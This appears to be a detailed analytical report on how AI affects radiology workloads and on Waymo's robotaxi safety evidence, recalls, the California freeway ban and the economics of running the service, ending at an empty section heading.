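Doctors ordered many more scans the last time reading them became much faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film, which staff had to develop and carry, with images on a screen. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change, according to Mousa. The median wait for an X-ray report also fell, from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had gone home and from 84 to 35 for patients admitted to hospital.

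No radiologists lost their jobs, Mousa writes. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, with no matching rise in visits to doctors. A doctor who expects to wait three days for a report may decide to treat the patient without one, but a shorter wait makes the scan worth ordering. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to a fall in price, and in this case it responded mostly to shorter waits. If use grows by more than efficiency does, total work increases. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the 19th century.

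The evidence that faster reading caused the boom is suggestive but not conclusive. It combines productivity data from one Canadian hospital with usage figures from the United States, and scanners were also getting faster at the time.

### Why this doesn't explain the last decade

The same mechanism doesn't explain the years since Hinton's forecast, because it requires doctors to get their reports sooner, and American doctors have been getting them later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* reports that the average time from scan to interpretation for Medicare patients rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 in 2023. It rose another 27% in 2024, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), which would bring it to about 6 hours. Waits were roughly flat until 2021 and then climbed steeply. CT had the largest increase over the decade, at 381%.

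Demand therefore grew even though waiting times were rising. The researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), suggest that the number of emergency scans and the number of images in each scan have grown beyond what the workforce and its technology can handle. Hinton's explanation in 2026, that cheaper reading led to more scans, doesn't fit this record. It may still prove right in the future if software makes reading much faster than it has so far.

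Even then, faster reports might not lead to more scans, because hospitals also need technologists, the staff who operate the scanners. The American College of Radiology says a shortage of technologists increasingly limits how many scans hospitals can do.

The commenter on Mousa's essay thought rules and payment explained radiologists' job security much better than elastic demand did. Medicare pays for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading. Such rules keep a radiologist involved in every case, however good the software is, but they don't stop hospitals from using software to help radiologists work faster. British departments were free to use software this way, and it saved them little. Rules about who reads a scan also can't explain why doctors ordered so many more scans. Scan numbers rose in the NHS too, where most consultants receive a salary, so growth doesn't depend on paying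 radiologists for each scan.

The most likely reason demand for radiologists kept rising over the last decade is that doctors ordered more scans for each patient, and software did not save enough time to compensate. The rules made less difference while few programs could have replaced a radiologist anyway. They will matter much more now that some models match specialists on whole categories of scan.

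### The dispute of 2026

Some hospital executives think that point has already arrived. Mitchell Katz runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the country. On 25 March 2026, he told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," if the rules changed, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Katz proposed that AI read images first and radiologists check only those it marked as abnormal. He expected major savings and better access to breast cancer screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

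David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that among women not at high risk, a negative result from its AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared everyone without looking at any images would be wrong only about 50 times in 10,000. It still implies that the AI misses few cancers, but it is far below the rate of interval cancers in the Swedish trial, so Westchester probably counted misses differently or over a shorter period.

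Mammography is nevertheless the best example Katz could have chosen, given the results of that trial. But in the Swedish programme at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas under Katz's plan no doctor would look at most women's scans. The plan would also replace fewer radiologists than it might seem, because Katz was talking about mammograms and X-rays, and a complex CT scan can take far longer to read than an X-ray.

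Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". In *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*, Quee (2026), president of the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, asked the hospitals' leaders to "value healers over algorithms". Suhail is surely right that software would miss some cancers, but radiologists miss some too, and the better arrangement is the one that harms fewer patients.

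Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much money replacing radiology staff with AI would save. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, these staff account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. This is a strong argument against relying on AI to rescue hospital finances, but most hospital executives would still want to save tens of millions of dollars.

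The most careful reply was *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* by Seth, a radiologist who also works for the software company Rad AI. Seth argues that reading a scan includes judging what a finding means for a particular patient, and that without a radiologist, nobody would clearly be responsible for a mistake. But Seth also thinks software will very likely be able to interpret scans alone eventually, once it has passed tests in many kinds of hospital and the law has settled who is responsible for errors.

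Katz's case is stronger on waiting times than on money. In 2024/25 the NHS failed to report more than a million imaging studies within its 28-day target, and 79% of heads of British radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of staff shortages. Because those patients did not have a radiologist ready to read their scans at once, a fair test of software working alone would compare it with the wait that patients actually face.

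## Rare events on the road and the miles needed to prove safety

Hospitals can use imperfect software to read scans because a radiologist still checks each one. Nobody is at the wheel of a driverless car to correct its mistakes, so before it carries passengers, its developer has to know that it will seldom fail. Cars could drive themselves in demonstrations by 2007, but it took until about 2023 for driverless cars to cover enough miles to show that they are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They still have not covered enough to show the same for deaths.

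### From desert races to an empty driver's seat

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished. Carnegie Mellon University's went the farthest, getting stuck after about seven miles. DARPA held a second race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five vehicles completed it. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

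The desert had no traffic, and DARPA gave the teams a list of coordinates to follow, so a vehicle mostly had to find firm ground along a known route. Stanley measured the nearby ground with lasers and used a camera to look further ahead for surfaces that resembled it. The third race, in November 2007, was on a closed air force base. Vehicles had to obey traffic law, give way at junctions and merge with other cars, but the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

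Google started its project in 2009 with leading members of both winning teams, including Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. In 2010 the team met an early goal of driving ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel having to take over. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Two years later Waymo began regular tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The driverless service opened to the public there in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and part of Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

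Ten years passed between Google's thousand miles and a public service. Even then, Waymo gave the service a small operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the system has to work. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, reports that Waymo's cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles around Phoenix in 2020. By 2024 the figure was 20.9 million a year.

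### What a thousand good miles can show

Driving 1,000 miles without a mistake is almost no evidence that a car is safe, because people crash so rarely. In an early comparison, Waymo's researchers put the human rate at 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 357,000 miles. Most Americans take more than 25 years to drive that far. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would complete Google's ten routes without an injury crash 97 times out of 100. A car a hundred times as dangerous would do so three times out of four.

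Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 how many miles would be enough to prove safety. Let *r* be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

Now suppose that a driverless car fails exactly as often as human drivers do. If it would have only a 5% chance of getting through *n* miles without a failure, then a car that does get through them is probably better than that. To reach a level of confidence *C*, set e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and take logarithms of both sides:

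*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than human drivers, a self-driving car must drive about three times the average distance they cover between failures, without a failure of its own. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google had 55 test cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. For injuries, the requirement is in the low millions of miles, depending on how researchers count them. A rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles requires about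 1.1 million failure-free miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles requires 3.9 million.

Real cars do have injury crashes, so they need more miles than this minimum. Waymo passed a million driverless miles in early 2023, and its researchers reported a clear reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million. The minimum for deaths is about 250 times the minimum for injuries, and measuring the death rate precisely takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

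A developer can hardly drive hundreds of millions of miles without first putting a large fleet on the road. Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. If regulators demanded proof about death rates before allowing a service, that proof would therefore be nearly impossible to obtain. Waymo avoided this problem by expanding city by city and collecting evidence about less serious crashes at each stage.

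### Waymo's safety record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car, up to January 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the paper passed peer review. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers did. The largest reduction was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

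Waymo's newest figures, on its regularly updated safety page, cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. About a third of those miles were in Phoenix, and most of the rest were in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
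| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and the Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by an inattentive driver behind the car.

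### How researchers estimate the human rate

The human crash rate used for comparison comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because the company has driven too few driverless miles on them for a separate comparison. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. This matters because the resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

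Drivers don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo must tell the federal government about every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Researchers estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's team raises the police count by nearly half. This correction is reasonable, and without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%. The team doesn't correct the human counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

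A subtler mistake is to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the smaller number would make a robotaxi fleet look much worse than it is.

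### What critics dispute

The main weakness of these studies is that Waymo did most of them itself. The IIHS study is the best check so far. It covered every crash that companies had reported for highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024, except for duplicates, crashes on private property and trivial events such as a scraped undercarriage. That left 736 crashes. Based on the description of each crash, the study judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of them.

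Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of police-reported crashes was 68% below the human rate, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study includes no rate for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, because only Waymo published its mileage.

The IIHS results varied more between cities than Waymo's do. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The results differ from Waymo's partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries. IIHS also compared Waymo with whole urban areas, whereas Waymo's method adjusts for its cars spending much of their time in dense, crash-prone districts. The IIHS figure for San Francisco may therefore be too pessimistic. But IIHS made subjective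 judgements about what people would report, and its mileage data still came from Waymo.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addresses the age of cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No comparable figures exist for sober and attentive drivers, or for taxi drivers, because nobody publishes how far they drive. The average driver is the right standard for estimating how robotaxis would change the number of injuries on the road, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful human driver.

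Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. This probably explains only a little of the reduction in injuries, because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, and the cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The comparison's remaining gaps are time of day, which is missing from the mileage data for human drivers, and snow, which hardly falls in the cities studied.

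Crash statistics also miss harm that doesn't involve a collision. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, but they could matter a great deal to a patient. They are also one reason a fleet with an excellent crash record can still anger a city's emergency services.

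### Fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock's example requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, so the company is not as close to meeting that requirement as its mileage suggests.

On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light. A 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robotaxi incidents. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo. The company said its car was giving way to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove off.

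Two or three Waymo cars had been in fatal crashes by June 2026, unless the count is missing cases for which no police report was available. Waymo's published rates imply about three serious crashes in total, a category that includes deaths, with two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area.

The Waymos appear blameless in both known cases, but these still count because the human death rate includes blameless drivers too. Leaving out the crashes that Waymo didn't cause would mean doing the same for people, which would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles needed.

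Kalra and Paddock also give a version of the formula for cars that have had some failures. It calculates how many miles would make so few failures unlikely (5% or less) if the cars were only as safe as human drivers.

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Two or three fatal crashes are therefore compatible with a death rate well below the human one, or with no difference. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths, not vehicles, and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths and says it has driven too few miles to make one.

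Waymo is adding miles quickly. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. But even if its cars were half as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, one or two more fatal crashes would probably happen before then, and each would raise the number of miles needed.

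For now, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this makes it likely that the cars will also prove to reduce deaths. However, simulating human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

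### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's fleet had very likely done this before, because it was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's software had long had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the rule had caused no trouble around school buses until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The change caused some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus to drive on, because the software wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote. The company knew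 of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, so the cars seldom have to be taken out of service.

Twelve citations in about seven weeks is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. The commercial fleet met the problem within weeks, but a test fleet the size of Google's in 2015 might have driven for years without meeting it. The episode also shows a weakness in the mileage formula, which assumes the car stays the same. A company can't count every old mile as evidence for new software, because an update that improves most driving can still introduce a rare fault.

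Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the changes. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the district had recorded 23 incidents in total and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Austin asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

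One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistance employee in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers clearly break this law too. Still, it is worrying that the car had already stopped and then drove on after bad advice, because the system relies on people for unusual situations.

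On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an offence can lead to a citation only if someone notices it.

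NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but higher speeds make mistakes more dangerous, and construction crews often work there at night with only cones and signs to protect them.

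In April 2026 six Waymos around Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, says the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

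Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The school-bus fault and some of the freeway entries occurred because the software had two sensible goals, such as staying out of a bus's way and waiting for children, and put the wrong one first. Developers can correct such a conflict once they have seen it, but a great many conflicts are possible, and most are rare.

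The freeway entries also show that cars with the same software can fail together. Seven copies of one program may well make the same unusual mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers are unlikely to do unless something about the road misleads them all. The mileage formula assumes that failures are independent, so even after many miles without a failure, it may understate the risk of many cars failing at once.

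Flooded lanes are another rare hazard on higher-speed roads. Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow down for one but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### The California freeway ban

The June fix did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three Waymos drove into lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

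The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 came upon a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass them, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and a video spread widely online.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating them on the state's freeways starting 11 November, in an order that became public on 17 November. A spokesperson told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard to the public, and noted that they had continued after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

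The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as affected. Rides on ordinary streets continued. Waymo said it was restricting freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

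The ban is consistent with Waymo's safety record. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. The DMV didn't need to wait for someone to be hurt, because construction workers behind cones have little protection from a car at freeway speed and Waymo had failed twice to fix the problem.

### Two recalls on one day

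On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. In late November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and had stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime.

The other concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. As Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, officers sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual signals. This is hard for software because a gesture can mean different things depending on where the officer is looking, and an instruction to wait still applies after the officer's arm comes down. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked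 its view. A person would normally remember the instruction and wait. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timetable. Waymo still tests on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. But its whole fleet recorded only 11 closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, so a much smaller group of test cars could drive for months without one even if the next fix doesn't work. Waymo will probably have to send test cars to lane closures deliberately or set up closures on a private track.

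## What it takes to run a robotaxi service

California's freeway ban kept Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Those rides need people and buildings as well as software. Somebody has to map the streets, charge and clean the cars, help a car when its software can't handle a situation, and fetch it when it breaks down. Waymo has to arrange most of this again in every new city, so its service can't spread the way a phone app does.

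### Maps, depots and people

A robotaxi company first chooses its operational design domain, the places and conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. In a new city, Waymo normally opens about 50 square miles, enough for most of downtown and the neighbourhoods around it, a company spokesperson told The Colorado Sun (2026). It adds more as it gains confidence, and its Phoenix area now covers 350 square miles. Weather can shrink the domain at short notice. Storms interrupted the San Francisco Bay Area service between 23 and 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service.

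Waymo's cars carry lidar, a sensor that sends out pulses of light and measures distances by how long the light takes to return. Before Waymo launches in a city, its cars map the streets in three dimensions. The software can then compare what the sensors detect with where the map shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be.

The cars are electric, and they earn nothing while they charge or wait for a cleaner. Ming Maa, whose company Moove runs Waymo's fleet in Phoenix, said in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) that a mid-sized market needs four to six depots. With fewer depots, cars would have to drive further without passengers to reach one. Brett Hauser, who heads the depot builder Voltera, told Axios that a depot needs 4 to 12 megawatts of power, which is hard to find in the middle of a city. Depots so far have been near the bottom of that range. Voltera's ten sites have 40 megawatts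 in total, and the four that another supplier, Terawatt, added in November have nearly 22, according to EVwire.

A depot also needs neighbours who will tolerate cars coming and going all night. George, writing for the motoring site InsideEVs, describes signs in San Francisco's Inner Richmond with pleas not to summon Waymos in the evening because of the noise.

Waymo pays other companies to do much of the depot work. Avis runs its Dallas depot, Avomo runs its operations in Austin and Atlanta, and the ride-hailing company Lyft is building an 80,000-square-foot hub for it in Nashville, according to Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026). In Dallas, Avis provides the infrastructure, maintains the cars and gets them ready for service, WardsAuto (2025) reports. Car-rental companies already know how to do most of this, which may be why Hertz has also set up a business to manage robotaxis.

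Nobody watches each car continuously, but remote staff get an alert if something seems wrong, such as a door left open too long. A car can also stop and send them a request for help. The staff give advice, but the software still does the driving. If that isn't enough, a local crew switches the car to manual and drives it away. Crews can't always do this quickly. After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, some Waymos blocked traffic for hours, and tow trucks had to remove them after their batteries died. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

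### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo announced its Denver service in September 2025 and began mapping the city that month. Employees sat in the driver's seat while the company compared the software's driving with its performance elsewhere and looked for local differences. When Waymo finds any, it adjusts the software, then tests it in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes this procedure and says that each new city needs fewer adjustments than the last.

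The next stage is to take the employee out of the driver's seat. In Denver, Waymo's staff began riding as passengers in July 2026, according to an earlier article in The Colorado Sun. Meanwhile, the company was preparing depots, arranging training with the fire department and keeping local officials informed. It admitted its first public riders on 1 September from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The last step is to open the service to anyone who downloads the app.

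| Step | Dallas | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| First public riders | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Open to anyone | August 2026 | Still to come at the September launch |

Dallas took about seven months to reach its first public riders and another six to open fully. Denver took a year to reach its first riders. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in an interview reprinted by Claims Journal (2026) that a city can go from mapping to paid rides in "a matter of months", but that places without rules for robotaxis take much longer. Waymo's schedule for Munich is longer than Denver's. According to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company planned to start mapping Munich within weeks of its August 2026 announcement and hopes to carry the public there in late 2027.

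Waymo now opens service in a new city much faster than before. In the Phoenix area, three years passed between its first regular tests with an empty driver's seat and a service open to the public. In Dallas, the empty-seat tests started in late 2025, only a few months before the first public riders. Waymo also opens several cities at once, growing from three markets at the start of 2025 to ten in March 2026 and 15 by October.

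New cities start with few cars, however. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg count from September, when San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, together about two thirds of the fleet. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens each. For now, expanding around an established city probably brings in more riders than opening in a new one. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in five places it already served, including Los Angeles and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

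### Growth in rides

Waymo reports its rides in round numbers at irregular intervals. The 2024 figures come from The Star's *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US* (2024) and Mathews's *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024). The April 2025 and March 2026 figures come from Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

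| Date | Paid rides per week | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 1,000,000 | |

Weekly rides rose tenfold in 22 months, but the last column rises only slowly. The first doubling took three months and the latest took eleven. Between 2024 and early 2026, growth was closer to linear, with about 20,000 more weekly rides each month, than to compound.

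Waymo (2025) said in December that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and Mawakana repeated the target in February. To reach it, Waymo would have needed to add more than 50,000 weekly rides every month after March, over twice its best rate so far. The company has given the same figure of half a million weekly rides for eight months, and Alphabet, its parent company, left weekly rides out of its last two earnings calls.

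The real number has probably grown. Waymo's fleet grew by about 16% between June and November, and FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. The target is still almost certainly out of reach. Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month would put Waymo close to it, but it includes 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone. All of California, including Los Angeles, recorded only 1.53 million rides in its busiest month.

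### Empty miles and remote help in California

California requires robotaxi companies to file detailed figures every quarter, which makes it the best place to see what a ride involves. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the filing for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, while its cars drove 33.3 million miles, 18% more. The cars carried no riders for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%.

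The drop in rides seems to have been temporary. Ridership was weak in July and August, when freeway rides were paused or only partly restored, but rose to a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier, though only 8% above the previous peak in April.

The empty miles are a bigger problem for the business. The average passenger travelled 4.25 miles, but the cars drove 8.2 miles for every ride. The Colorado Sun cites an average Waymo fare of $19.69 in 2026, from the price-comparison tool RideWise. At that price, a ride brings in $4.63 for each mile the passenger travels but only $2.41 for each mile the car drives, and empty miles also wear out tyres and batteries. If the cost of driving a mile stayed the same, the increase in empty driving since the spring made each passenger mile about 13% more expensive to provide.

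Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to get from one passenger to the next. Hubbard suggests three reasons why it increased: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing new areas, or Waymo may have spread them badly while freeway service was returning. The last two would be temporary. The share of miles with a passenger had climbed from 45% to about 58% as the California service matured, so it could well climb again. But if the fleet is too large for demand at the current fare, Waymo will have to lower prices or add cars more slowly.

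Empty robotaxis also use the streets almost for free. Awad Abdelhalim, a transport researcher at MIT, found that Waymo's California cars spent an average of 18 minutes without a passenger between rides in 2025. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, he estimates that driving the same distance in petrol cars would have cost about $2.7 million in fuel taxes, and that parking for the idle hours would have cost $17 million to $27 million. Together, these come to between 30 and 45 cents a mile over 66.7 million miles. Charging for empty cruising, as Abdelhalim recommends, would noticeably raise operators' costs.

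Remote assistance looks like a smaller expense. The filing lists 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. That is too often for Waymo to do without the staff, but it averages only 73 stops an hour across a California fleet of more than 2,000 cars. If each stop took five minutes, about six people working at once could handle the average load. Waymo would need several times that many to cover nights, breaks and busy evenings, and others to answer passengers, but still far fewer people than cars.

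The number of stops per mile did not fall between the two quarters, so the amount of remote help grows with the distance the cars drive, including the half they drive empty. Waymo can't yet count on better software to lower the cost of that help.

### Funding and losses

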